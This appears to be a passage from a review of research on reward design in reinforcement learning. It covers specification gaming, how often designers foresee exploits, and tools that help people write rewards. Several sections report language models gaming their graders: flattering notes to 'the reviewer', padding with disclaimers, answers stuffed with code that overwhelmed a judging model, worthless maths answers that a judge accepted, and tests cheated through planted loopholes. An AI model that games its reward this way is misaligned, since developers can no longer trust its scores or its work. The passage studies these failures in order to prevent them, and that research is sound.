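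The best reward that Booth and colleagues found for Hungry Thirsty at the standard settings does not depend on thirst, unlike the earlier winner. Their agents trained for 400,000 steps, divided into short runs, and may have had less need for a hint about water. Booth and colleagues could not test the earlier winner exactly because their nine values did not include −0.01. The two results are compatible if the best reward depends on how the agent learns, as Singh and colleagues had argued.

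In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked when a reward that differs from the designer's goal is useful. Their agent searches three short corridors for a worm and plans a fixed number of steps ahead, although the worm can be up to eight steps away. They compared a reward for eating worms with one that also gives a bonus for actions the agent has not taken recently. The bonus did not help an agent that could not plan at all or one that could plan eight steps ahead. It helped agents between these extremes a great deal, sometimes more than planning two steps further did.

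In a harder version, the agent cannot see the worm until it reaches it and does not remember where it has looked. Although the designer's only goal was for the agent to eat worms, an agent rewarded only for eating found less than one worm in 100,000 steps, far fewer than an agent that moved at random. An agent given the best combined reward found about 75 worms per 1,000 steps.

These experiments support tuning the reward when the learner is limited. They also suggest that the benefit shrinks as learners improve, so a reward that suits today's algorithm may hold back a better one. But tuned rewards can evidently carry over when they address a weakness that the learners or environments have in common. Sorg and colleagues also trained a two-jointed arm to swing its tip above a line, using a Q-learning agent that represented the arm's position at different levels of detail. Roughly the same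 reward, the height of the tip minus 0.1, was best at every level. A reward they tuned for a grid with a dark room also worked almost as well on a grid with a strong wind as the reward they tuned for the wind.

### Defining the reward twice

Booth and colleagues propose reconciling the two views by defining the reward twice. The task reward specifies the problem and stays the same for everyone, while the training reward is a setting of the learner, like the learning rate, and may differ between algorithms. They note that the discount factor already plays both roles. Keeping hints in a separate function serves the same purpose and, as Knox points out, also lets the writer discount them differently.

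In Hungry Thirsty, the task reward would be [0, 0, 1, 1]. A Q-learning agent with a single long life could train on [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], and a PPO agent could train on the task reward itself, which was the best of the 107 rewards for PPO. The researchers would score both agents by the task reward. A training reward that works with only one algorithm would then be no more of a fault than a learning rate that works with only one. For a fair comparison, the researchers would still have to put similar effort into tuning the training reward for each algorithm.

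The proposal makes the task reward easier to write because no agent has to learn from it. The reward can therefore be as sparse as the writer likes, even a single number at the end of a drive. But someone still has to specify it, and nobody has yet done that for driving.

Separating the training reward from the task reward also does not make the training reward valid. P23's reward would have looked fine as a training reward to anyone who scored the agent only with food nearby. The task reward exposes such a failure only if the writer tests the agent in the situations where it occurs.

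### Revisions that correct the task

Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate when a writer is openly designing hints, since hints are part of the solution. They also accept it when a trained agent's behaviour teaches the writer something about the task, provided the writer changes the reward only to reflect this new understanding. For example, someone who sees the robot arm jerk about while holding the cube may realise for the first time that smooth movement matters. A penalty for jerking then belongs in the task reward, because the writer wants smooth movement from any arm, however it learned. If the writer raises the reward for touching the cube because the arm is learning slowly, that change belongs in the training reward, because it is a response to one learner.

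The researchers gave participants in the grid-world study the metric, so participants had little reason to revise their idea of the task. They could edit a reward because it failed to express the metric, as P5 was trying to do, or to help the agent learn. Once a participant had a valid reward, only the second reason remained.

In the survey by Booth and colleagues, seven of the 24 practitioners had changed their latest reward because the agent was exploiting a loophole, and 13 because its performance had stopped improving at an unsatisfactory level. Eleven had changed the algorithm or its settings in response to such a plateau. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so these groups may overlap. Closing a loophole usually brings the reward closer to what the writer wants, but a change made to get past a plateau may only make the reward easier for that agent to learn from.

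## Foreseeing how a reward will be exploited

The practitioners who had changed a reward to close a loophole learned about the loophole from a trained agent. Some may not have known about it before then. Others may have expected problems and decided to fix them as they appeared, because training a simulated agent is often easier than thinking through everything it might do. A team may also know that its grader is weak and use it anyway because a better one costs more. An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted. It shows that the reward was flawed, but the designer may have foreseen the flaw.

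Few studies test foresight properly, by comparing a prediction made before training with what the agent then does. Most of the evidence consists of lists of past exploits and reports of exploits noticed during training.

### Lists of past exploits

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known collection of about 60 examples, which the DeepMind researchers compiled from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block over instead. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked only because of a bug in the simulator.

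Krakovna and colleagues think that the false assumptions behind such failures are mostly "details that simply never occurred to the designer". That is plausible for the Lego block, since the designer could easily have prevented the trick by also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face. But their examples describe only what the designer wanted and what the agent did, not what the designer expected to go wrong.

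The list also doesn't count successes. People have little reason to submit a reward that worked, so the 60 examples could come from a few hundred rewards or from many thousands. The list is useful as a checklist of what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a good learning algorithm may find an exploit that a poorer one misses. A designer therefore has to predict what a particular learner will find, and a reward that was safe may become unsafe when the algorithm improves.

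### What trial and error leaves behind

Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they audited. They suggest that designers had already removed any such loopholes through trial and error. A designer who notices a car driving in circles changes the reward and trains again before publishing. The absence of blatant exploits from published work is therefore no evidence that designers foresee them.

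A subtle exploit limits performance without ruining it. The audit's example is the racing car that kept to the middle of the track. The car could drive, so only someone who knew how racing drivers take corners, or had a faster lap to compare, would have noticed a problem. Its designers did notice, but they ended their trial and error without fixing it.

Designers can also miss exploits because they are rare. If an agent exploits its reward in one run out of 200, a designer who watches 20 runs has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual. Retraining can reveal an exploit, as it did with the simulated car that waited through green lights in some training runs. A designer who trained the car only once could easily have missed this behaviour.

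### Graders for language models

Companies that train language models need graders for many tasks, and they buy some of them from startups. In early 2026, Barber and Denain asked 18 people in this business what makes a good task, nine on calls and nine in writing. The interviewees' most consistent priority was a grader that a model cannot cheat. One researcher mentioned models that look up a solution or find a bug's fix in a later version of the same program. A startup founder said that checking a grader for such exploits takes "many many iterations".

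Designers who could list every exploit in advance would presumably need fewer revisions. But the founder's "many" could mean five or fifty. A revision may also address an exploit that the designer expected and tried but failed to block.

The interviewees who sell training tasks benefit if their customers believe good graders are hard to make, but researchers who use the tasks said much the same, which makes the claim more credible. Barber and Denain published the interviews in a newsletter for informal and opinionated pieces. They do not say how many people gave each answer, and they quote everyone anonymously.

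Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. The company Mechanize estimates that training then uses about $2,400 of computing per task. A task whose grader can be cheated may therefore waste more money than it cost to make, which helps explain why buyers care about cheating.

In the June 2026 post *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes reward faults that keep turning up in training records. In one example, a customer support agent earns reward when a ticket's status changes to "resolved", so it learns to mark tickets resolved while customers still have the problem. In another, a coding agent only has to pass the tests, so it learns to write the expected outputs into its program.

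A careful designer could probably predict both exploits without training anything, because both rewards depend on a sign of success that the agent can produce directly. Reading the reward alone would not reveal other faults the post describes. For instance, a simulated sales database may return old records when it is busy. The agent then makes a sensible decision based on wrong information, loses reward for it and learns to avoid the correct procedure. The post gives no counts, so it cannot show how common these faults are or how often designers miss them.

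Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes exploits found while training Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training after noticing that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, Anthropic froze its training environments (the simulated settings in which a model carries out its tasks) for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10 per cent of them for problems, including broken tasks and misconfigured software as well as exploits.

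Anthropic says it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Letting unvetted environments into training is closer to accepting a known risk than to failing to foresee one. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed specific automated warnings as false alarms when the environments were faulty. It does not say how often this happened, or how often reviewers were right to dismiss a warning.

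For a later experiment, Anthropic gathered 80 environments that models had exploited during training or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. The number in each group would give a rough idea of how many exploits people catch in advance, but it reports only the total.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an AI assistant exploited its grader. Gaia2 is a set of tasks for assistants on a simulated phone, such as finding out which city most of the user's friends live in. The grader compares the assistant's actions with a list that a person wrote for the task. It requires an exact match for things like an email's ID and uses a judging model to assess the wording of messages. When the researchers used this grader as a reward, the assistant learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judging model and led it to accept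 wrong answers. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a general check on the style of the answers.

They also report that the grader, apparently after its repair, agreed with human labels on 98 per cent of 450 attempts. A test like this can easily miss an exploit, because untrained agents do not write answers full of pointless code. Unless somebody thinks to add one to the test cases, the grader can match nearly all the human labels and still fail in training.

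### How much of a gain comes from grader errors

A model's reward can rise during training because the model is getting better or because it is collecting credit it does not deserve. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a grading model decided which criteria the answer met.

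Some training runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger but costs considerably more to run. Every 25 training steps, three leading models from different companies checked the grader's decisions on 300 test questions per subject. The researchers looked only at criteria that the grader had just begun to credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three checkers reject / weight of all new credits

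The table compares this rate with the grader's errors on the untrained model's answers, where a credit counts as wrong if most of the checkers rejected it.

| Grader and subject | Share of all criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
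| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Eventually, more than half of the new credit given by the weaker grader was undeserved. The model trained with this grader reached its highest score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the grader's scores kept rising.

The exploitation rate probably overstates how much the model learned to exploit. A grader that makes random mistakes will credit some criteria by accident, and each accident counts as a new credit if the grader rejected the same criterion 25 steps earlier. The increase in the rate over time is better evidence, because random mistakes alone would not become more common.

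The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error. In 36 per cent of cases, the graders accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35 per cent, they gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29 per cent, they accepted something on the right topic that did not meet the criterion. These shares hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders.

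Someone who had examined the graders' mistakes before training could thus have predicted fairly well which kinds of mistake the model would exploit. The error rates before training even ranked the four runs correctly. With only four runs, this could be luck, but checking a grader on a few hundred answers takes little work.

A better grader did not solve the whole problem, because the rubrics also had gaps. On the medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model 86 per cent of the time, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model 78 per cent of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and only 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out.

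An automated system wrote these rubrics, so human designers are not to blame for the imbalance. But the rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench have a similar one, with 76 per cent of the weight on things to include. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether a different balance would have prevented the decline in quality, and they trained only once with each combination of grader and subject.

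### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) came closer to testing prediction directly. Its graders are models that compare an answer to a maths problem with the correct answer. They sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. These flaws are fairly easy to find, but a grader may have a dozen of them, and a model in training may exploit only one or two.

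The researchers took two measurements before training. They sampled 4,000 answers from the starting model to see how often it gives each kind of worthless answer. They also tried each one on the judge for 471 problems to see how often the judge accepts it. They call the result of multiplying the two the exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × frequency × acceptance rate

This is the expected number of rewards that worthless answers earn per step at the start of training. A flaw does harm only if the model happens to produce answers that exploit it and the judge rewards them.

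In one run, the starting model gave answers that claimed to be correct on the authority of an advanced algorithm 2.1 per cent of the time, and the judge accepted 61 per cent of them. It gave answers that claimed to be provable, but proved nothing, only 0.6 per cent of the time, and the judge accepted 90 per cent of those. With 256 answers per step, the exposures are

256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3

256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4

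The measure therefore predicts that the model will exploit the appeal to authority first, although the empty proof fools the judge more easily. The model did exploit the appeal to authority first, at step 60.

Lyu and colleagues' model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, gave one of the 14 kinds of worthless answer in only 19 of 174,760 responses. To get any exploitation, they had to fine-tune it on its own correct answers with some replaced by worthless ones. Each kind made up 0.3 per cent of the examples for one starting model, 1.2 per cent for another and 4.0 per cent for a third, in an order that varied between kinds. They then did 36 training runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. They counted a kind of worthless answer as exploited when undeserved rewards for it rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests.

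The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The researchers then did ten more runs, recording their predictions before training. In four of these, a rule blocked one kind of worthless answer, and in the other six, the fine-tuning examples contained only two kinds. The table shows how often each measure identified the kind that the model exploited first.

| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | One kind blocked (4) | Only two kinds planted (6) |
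|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Frequency alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The last two columns make the single measures look worse than they usually are, because the researchers chose cases in which exposure disagreed with one of them. They also required a clear favourite in the runs with two kinds, and dropped four starting models without one. The six correct predictions therefore provide little evidence about close contests.

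The acceptance rate does better in another comparison. When an exploited and an unexploited kind of answer are picked at random from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure scores the exploited one higher 97 per cent of the time, and the acceptance rate alone does so 94 per cent of the time. A designer who can test only the judge therefore loses little predictive accuracy. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than guessing would, at 38 per cent. In one pair of judges, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one only once.

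This seems to conflict with the rubric study, in which the grader with more errors was also the one that models exploited more. The results probably differ because the flaws were of different kinds. The errors in the rubric study were in grading ordinary answers that the untrained model already gave, so an ordinary test could reveal them. An ordinary test of a maths judge contains hardly any single brackets, so it would rarely reveal a flaw in how the judge grades them.

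Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began at a step number of about 280 divided by the exposure, which gives step 84 for the appeal to authority above. In all nine later runs with a correctly predicted winner, exploitation began within the range that the researchers had recorded beforehand, though the ranges were wide (steps 44 to 153 for the appeal to authority).

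Difficulty turned out to matter as much as the judge. The model never exploited its judge on easy problems, even when the exposure was high. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem and gives each accepted answer a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. On hard problems the judge accepted about 20 per cent of answers, which gives an accepted answer a weight of 1.9. On easy problems it accepted about 64 per cent, for a weight of 0.7. An undeserved reward on a hard problem thus changes the model more than twice as much, because the model rarely earns a deserved one.

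The same arithmetic explains the one wrong prediction. The judge accepted the worthless answer that was expected to win in 30 per cent of cases, but it accepted 26 per cent of all answers. The worthless answer therefore did barely better than average, so training did not favour it.

Correctly predicting an exploit is of limited use for repairing a grader. In two runs, the researchers blocked the kind of answer the model had exploited first, and the model began exploiting another kind only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In several other runs, one exploit replaced another during training. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, because it describes the model at the start of training.

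The method's main limit is that it can only rank flaws that somebody has already listed. All 14 kinds of worthless answer came from earlier research. A designer who had not thought of pointless code, for example, could not have calculated its exposure. The researchers also tested only one small model, and only on maths problems whose answers are whole numbers. Because they planted the exploits, the study shows much more about what happens once a model is using an exploit than about how it first starts to use one.

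### Predicting when exploitation takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predict when exploitation of a known flaw will take over. They trained models on programming problems with one of two deliberate loopholes. One let the model supply its own tests, and the other let it write the answers to visible examples into its program. They define the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are exploits.

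Their simulator tracks three probabilities for each problem: that the model solves it, exploits the loophole or does something else. It learns from completed runs how solving one problem or exploiting its loophole changes these probabilities on the others. After learning from ten runs of a small model, it predicted when a larger model would typically start exploiting the loophole under eight untried training plans, with an average error of 11 per cent. Using five real runs of each plan to predict five others gave an error of 24 per cent. The difference reflects the wide variation between repeated runs as much as the quality of the simulator.

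The onset changed a great deal with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, even though the loopholes and rewards stayed the same. Using the simulator, the researchers chose four problem orderings that delayed the onset by 97 per cent on average compared with four ordinary ones. A model that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Prime Intellect, which sells training tools, likewise argues that exploitation depends on the course of training as well as on the written reward. If so, designers could not predict from the reward alone when an exploit would emerge.

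Deng and colleagues' simulator requires even more advance knowledge than the exposure method does. Someone must already have found the loophole, written a program to detect its use and watched a model exploit it in earlier runs. A team can then use the simulator to help decide how long it can safely train, but not to anticipate a new exploit.

### Have human designers been tested?

We found no study that asked reward designers to predict exploits and then scored their answers. The predictions in the two studies above come from a formula and a simulator. The practitioners who compared rewards for Hungry Thirsty by reading them only had to say which was better overall, not name an exploit.

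A few people left some record of what they expected. P23 in the grid-world study foresaw that the agent might settle at the water, but apparently did not work out how small the reward for staying there had to be to prevent this.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports the opposite mistake, in which researchers expected models to learn exploits more easily than they did. The researchers built about 750 programming problems whose graders had 26 kinds of deliberate flaw, and included hints from which a model could in principle work out each flaw. Models from the Qwen 3 family learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions told them to look for exploits.

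EleutherAI then fine-tuned four models on examples of half the exploits and tested them on the other half. When told to look for exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 per cent. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the grader in about 25 per cent of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 per cent. A designer who knew everything about the graders and how well each model could exploit them could still have been wrong about which model would do so without being told to.

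The experiment by Lyu and colleagues would be a convenient test for human forecasters, because it has a fixed list of 14 kinds of worthless answer and the first exploit in each of its 12 runs is known. A forecaster who saw only the judges' acceptance rates, and always picked the kind with the highest rate, would correctly predict the first exploit in six runs.

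## Methods tested for helping people write better rewards

In the studies described so far, people wrote or judged rewards with little help. A few research groups have given people a procedure or a tool and measured whether their rewards improved. Most of these tests are small, and some recent proposals have not been tested with people.

### A separate reward for each environment

Writers usually tune one reward on several training environments at once, and a change that fixes the agent's behaviour in one environment often makes it worse in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, ask the writer for a separate reward for each environment and use a program to combine them.

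Simply averaging the weights would not work well. Suppose a robot arm has to reach across a table, and only one of the training environments contains a vase. In the others, the weight for keeping away from the vase has no effect, so the writer may leave it at any value, and an average would mix these arbitrary values with the one that matters. The program looks instead at what each written reward makes the arm do. It assumes that writers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour by their own standards:

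P(written reward | intended reward, environment) ∝ exp(β × R)

R is the return, under the intended reward, of the path that the written reward produces, and β sets how reliable the writer is assumed to be. The program uses this to calculate the probability of each possible intended reward, multiplying the evidence from all the environments. The robot then plans with the probability-weighted average of these rewards.

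For example, suppose the arm can take a short path of 4 units that passes close to the vase or a detour of 6 units. Each unit costs 1 point, and the intended penalty for passing close to the vase is either 1 or 5, with equal probability. The writer's reward makes the arm take the detour, which has a return of −6 under either penalty. The short path has a return of −5 if the penalty is 1, which makes the writer's reward slightly odd, and −9 if the penalty is 5, which makes it sensible. With β = 1, and if half of all possible rewards lead to each path, the chance of writing a reward that produces the detour is 27 per cent if the penalty is 1 and 95 per cent if it is 5. The program therefore assigns a probability of 78 per cent to a penalty of 5, and it plans with an average penalty of about 4.1. An environment without a vase does not change this estimate.

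Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Thirty used sliders to set rewards for a grid with several kinds of terrain, and 60 set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Each person wrote a separate reward for each environment and also a single reward for all of them. The researchers timed both approaches and measured regret in new environments, which is how far the return under the true reward fell short of the best possible plan's. Averaged over the two studies, separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. People also found them easier to write.

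In the grid study, everyone wrote the separate rewards first. The researchers note that this may have slightly disadvantaged their method, because people had more practice by the time they wrote the single reward. But participants may also have been tired by then, which would favour the method. In the arm study, the researchers varied the order after a pilot showed strong learning effects. Separate rewards still did better, so the order probably doesn't explain their advantage.

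To check whether the improvement came from the program's inference rather than from dividing the work, the researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards. This reduced the single rewards' regret in the grid study, but the separate rewards still had significantly less regret in both studies.

In further experiments on the grid, with 80 people each, the method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. When every environment contained all five, people had to balance them all every time, and the method did about as well as writing a single reward. With only two kinds of terrain per environment, both methods were easy. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

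Given these conditions, the method would probably have helped participants less in the grid-world study by Booth and colleagues. In Hungry Thirsty, the agent can be hungry or thirsty in every layout, so a writer would have to set the same four numbers each time. Writing a reward for each layout would at least have made participants look at the layouts where food and water are far apart, which is where most of their rewards failed.

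The experiments also left out a hard part of writing rewards, which is deciding what the robot should do, because Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path they wanted. A planner then displayed the result of each reward, whereas people who train agents may wait hours or days to see one. The researchers expect the method to be most useful when testing a reward is slow, because it should require fewer tests, but they did not try it under those conditions.

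### Scoring a reward against a ranking

A different kind of aid tells writers how well a reward agrees with somebody's judgement before they train anything. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person ranks several examples of behaviour, a program ranks the same examples by their returns, and the coefficient measures the agreement:

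score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The 2025 paper illustrates it with the drives from Knox's lecture:

| Drive | Expected return | Rank by return | Rank by a person |
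|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Succeeds nine times in ten, otherwise crashes | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four drives form six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, staying parked versus the risky drive. There are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 0.67.

If the return for a crash were below −90, the risky drive would have a negative expected return and the score would rise to 1. The score would also be 1 if the list left out the risky drive, even though the reward would be just as bad. A high score therefore means little unless the list includes the kinds of behaviour the reward might get wrong. The score also counts every reversed pair equally, whether the mistake is trivial or fatal.

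Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change its score, and neither does adding potential-based hints if all the examples start in the same state. This is sensible, because neither change affects which behaviour is best. But it also means that a writer cannot tell from the score whether the numbers are too large for a particular learner, which was probably the problem with P20's final reward.

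People can rank only so many examples, so the researchers tested how many are needed. They scored 54 rewards for Hungry Thirsty on lists of different lengths and compared the results with scores from a list of 1,200. The average correlation was 0.83 for lists of 12, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. In a task this small, a dozen examples give a useful but rough score. To get variety, the researchers used runs by partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores on the metric. For a new task, someone has to produce such examples first.

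### Choosing between two rewards

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested whether the score helped 11 practitioners pick the better of two rewards. They were right 65 per cent of the time without help, 93 per cent when they saw each reward's score, and 95 per cent when they also saw a chart comparing the two rankings.

Participants also rated the work as less demanding with the score. On average they finished in about half the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to produce the ranking. The three people who had made no mistakes without help were slower with the chart.

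The conditions favoured the score. The researchers ranked the 12 runs by the task metric, which stood in for a domain expert, and then judged each reward by how well agents trained on it did on the same metric. The score therefore gave participants a summary of very nearly the right answer. A real expert might rank some runs inconsistently, or care about something the runs do not show. The study is good evidence that practitioners can use an accurate score, and that many of them cannot work out the same information from four numbers.

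### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder test, in which people had to set the weights themselves. Eleven practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated spacecraft landing between two flags, including weights for distance to the pad, speed, tilt, engine use, crashes and safe landings. Six saw the score after every change. The other five saw only the return of each run in the expert's ranked pairs, so they could still check each pair to see whether their reward agreed with the expert.

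The researchers trained five agents on each final reward and measured how often they landed on the pad. The landing rate averaged 63 per cent for the group with the score and 20 per cent for the group without it. The individual results, listed here from the lowest final score to the highest, are more mixed.

| Final score | Saw the score while tuning | Landings on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
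| 0.24 | No | 0% | 79 |
| 0.41 | No | 0% | 54 |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.61 | No | 0% | 21 |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.64 | No | 99% | 86 |
| 0.68 | No | 0% | 8 |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% | 55 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% | 89 |

Only one person in the group without the score wrote a reward that worked. If one more had, that group's average would have been about 40 per cent. The researchers report a p-value of 0.042 from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the score helped. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.08. The result is encouraging, but results from another dozen participants could easily overturn it.

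In the table, all three rewards that scored below 0.5 failed completely, but between 0.6 and 0.75 a higher score did not reliably mean a better reward. The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It agreed well with the expert, but agents trained on it rarely reached the pad. They may have had too little to learn from, or they may have landed safely elsewhere, since the reward did not require landing on the pad.

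The score made the work less tiring but only slightly reduced how often people adjusted their weights. Those who saw it made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't, and individual totals ranged from 5 to 89.

The expert was one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better run in each. Some of these choices were matters of opinion. For example, when both landers failed, the researcher might prefer one that crashed quickly to one that wasted fuel by hovering first. Another expert might not care, and the same reward would then get a different score. The researchers who developed the score ran both studies, and neither used rankings from an outside expert.

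The researchers also fitted the weights automatically to the same comparisons of 148 pairs, instead of having a person tune them, using a version of the score that a program can maximise directly. Agents trained on the fitted rewards landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, about as often as agents trained on rewards from people who had seen the score. Agents trained on the simulator's own reward, which is also a weighted sum written by hand, succeeded every time.

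### Showing writers where their reward fails

The score measures a reward on examples that somebody has already chosen. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that looks for new ones. The writer sets a reward for a few environments, and the program proposes another in which that reward may fail. The writer then revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

To choose an environment, the program keeps a sample of 500 rewards that the writer might have intended. It uses Ratner and colleagues' assumption that writers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environments they have seen. For each of 64 random environments, it then estimates how much the writer's next answer would narrow the possibilities. The most useful environments are those where the possible rewards lead to different behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, for example, rewards that lead to the same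 behaviour when food is near can lead to different behaviour when it is far away, so such a program would probably soon have proposed a layout with food and water in opposite corners.

In the test on people, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution wrote rewards for a simulated car that had to change lanes among other cars and traffic cones. After each version, they saw a new environment chosen by the program, at random, or because obstacles and other cars were close. The researchers had no true reward to compare with, so they counted violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding, speeding or leaving the road. Rewards written with the program's help led to the fewest violations on average, but the researchers do not report a statistical test of the difference.

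The environments that looked hardest were often not the most useful. In one case the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. In others it narrowly missed another car, which broke none of the seven rules but was clearly undesirable. Searching only for rule violations, which He and Dragan say is common in industry, would not have found these near misses.

The method needs a simulator that can produce the situations the agent will meet, and it has to plan the car's behaviour for every possible reward in every environment it considers. This took about four minutes per proposal for a simple car. He and Dragan say how to do this efficiently is still an open question when each plan requires training an agent.

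*CRED* (2026) applies a related idea to people's choices between behaviours, designing environments to make those choices more informative. It tested this with 25 people, who only compared behaviours, so the study does not show whether such environments help people who write rewards themselves.

### Deriving terms from objectives

Shi and Knox's procedure, which appeared in August 2026, begins earlier, with the choice of what to measure. The writer lists the objectives and an outcome for each, then draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which others. A program then selects the cheapest set of outcomes that covers all the ones that matter. An outcome is covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered.

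Suppose hard braking is the only cause of both passenger discomfort and brake wear. A term for hard braking then covers both, so the writer can drop the separate terms for discomfort and wear, which removes a source of double counting. If sharp turns also cause discomfort, the braking term no longer fully covers it.

This step has a drawback that the procedure does not resolve. Replacing an outcome, such as discomfort, with its cause, such as braking, can bring back the kind of term that the textbooks warn against, because braking is a way of driving. A car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian would lose points for it. Using the easier measure is safe only if the diagram is right in the situations that matter.

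To set the weights, the program asks the writer to choose between invented outcomes. Suppose the writer would accept at most somewhere between 0 and 64 extra minutes of travel to avoid one hard stop. The program first asks whether the writer would accept 32 extra minutes, then 16 or 48 depending on the answer, and so on. Six answers narrow the range to one minute. When there are more weights, each answer rules out some of the possible combinations of weights, and the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of weights.

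Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never contradict each other, because the program asks only about what is still undecided. But the program therefore cannot detect a mistake. If the true value is 20 minutes and the writer wrongly accepts 32, correct answers to the next five questions lead to a final range of 32 to 33 minutes. Repeating a few questions would be an easy safeguard. The paper contains no experiment or user study, so we do not know how often people make such mistakes.

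### Choosing between imagined outcomes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published a similar procedure in September 2026 for tasks where trial runs would be expensive or dangerous. Two language models, one playing the stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few things to measure. The program invents outcomes by picking a random total for each measure, such as the number of critical cases or the severity of lockdown. It asks which of two outcomes is better, choosing pairs on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree most. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two measures, which the researchers think will make them easier to compare.

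Tests of the procedure used simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. The resulting rewards were scored with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, with known rewards in place of an expert. In one insulin task, the reward scored 0.85 when a language model answered the procedure's questions from a written description of the goals, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. In one traffic task, the procedure scored about 0 and direct writing scored 0.27.

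Every answer in these tests came from a known reward or a language model, not from a person. The tests with known rewards used 1,000 or 2,000 answers, and at ten seconds each, 1,000 answers would take a person nearly three hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest a study with domain experts as a next step, partly because nobody knows whether people can sensibly compare outcomes that could never happen. The same question applies to Shi and Knox's procedure, which also asks about invented outcomes.

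### Using the aids together

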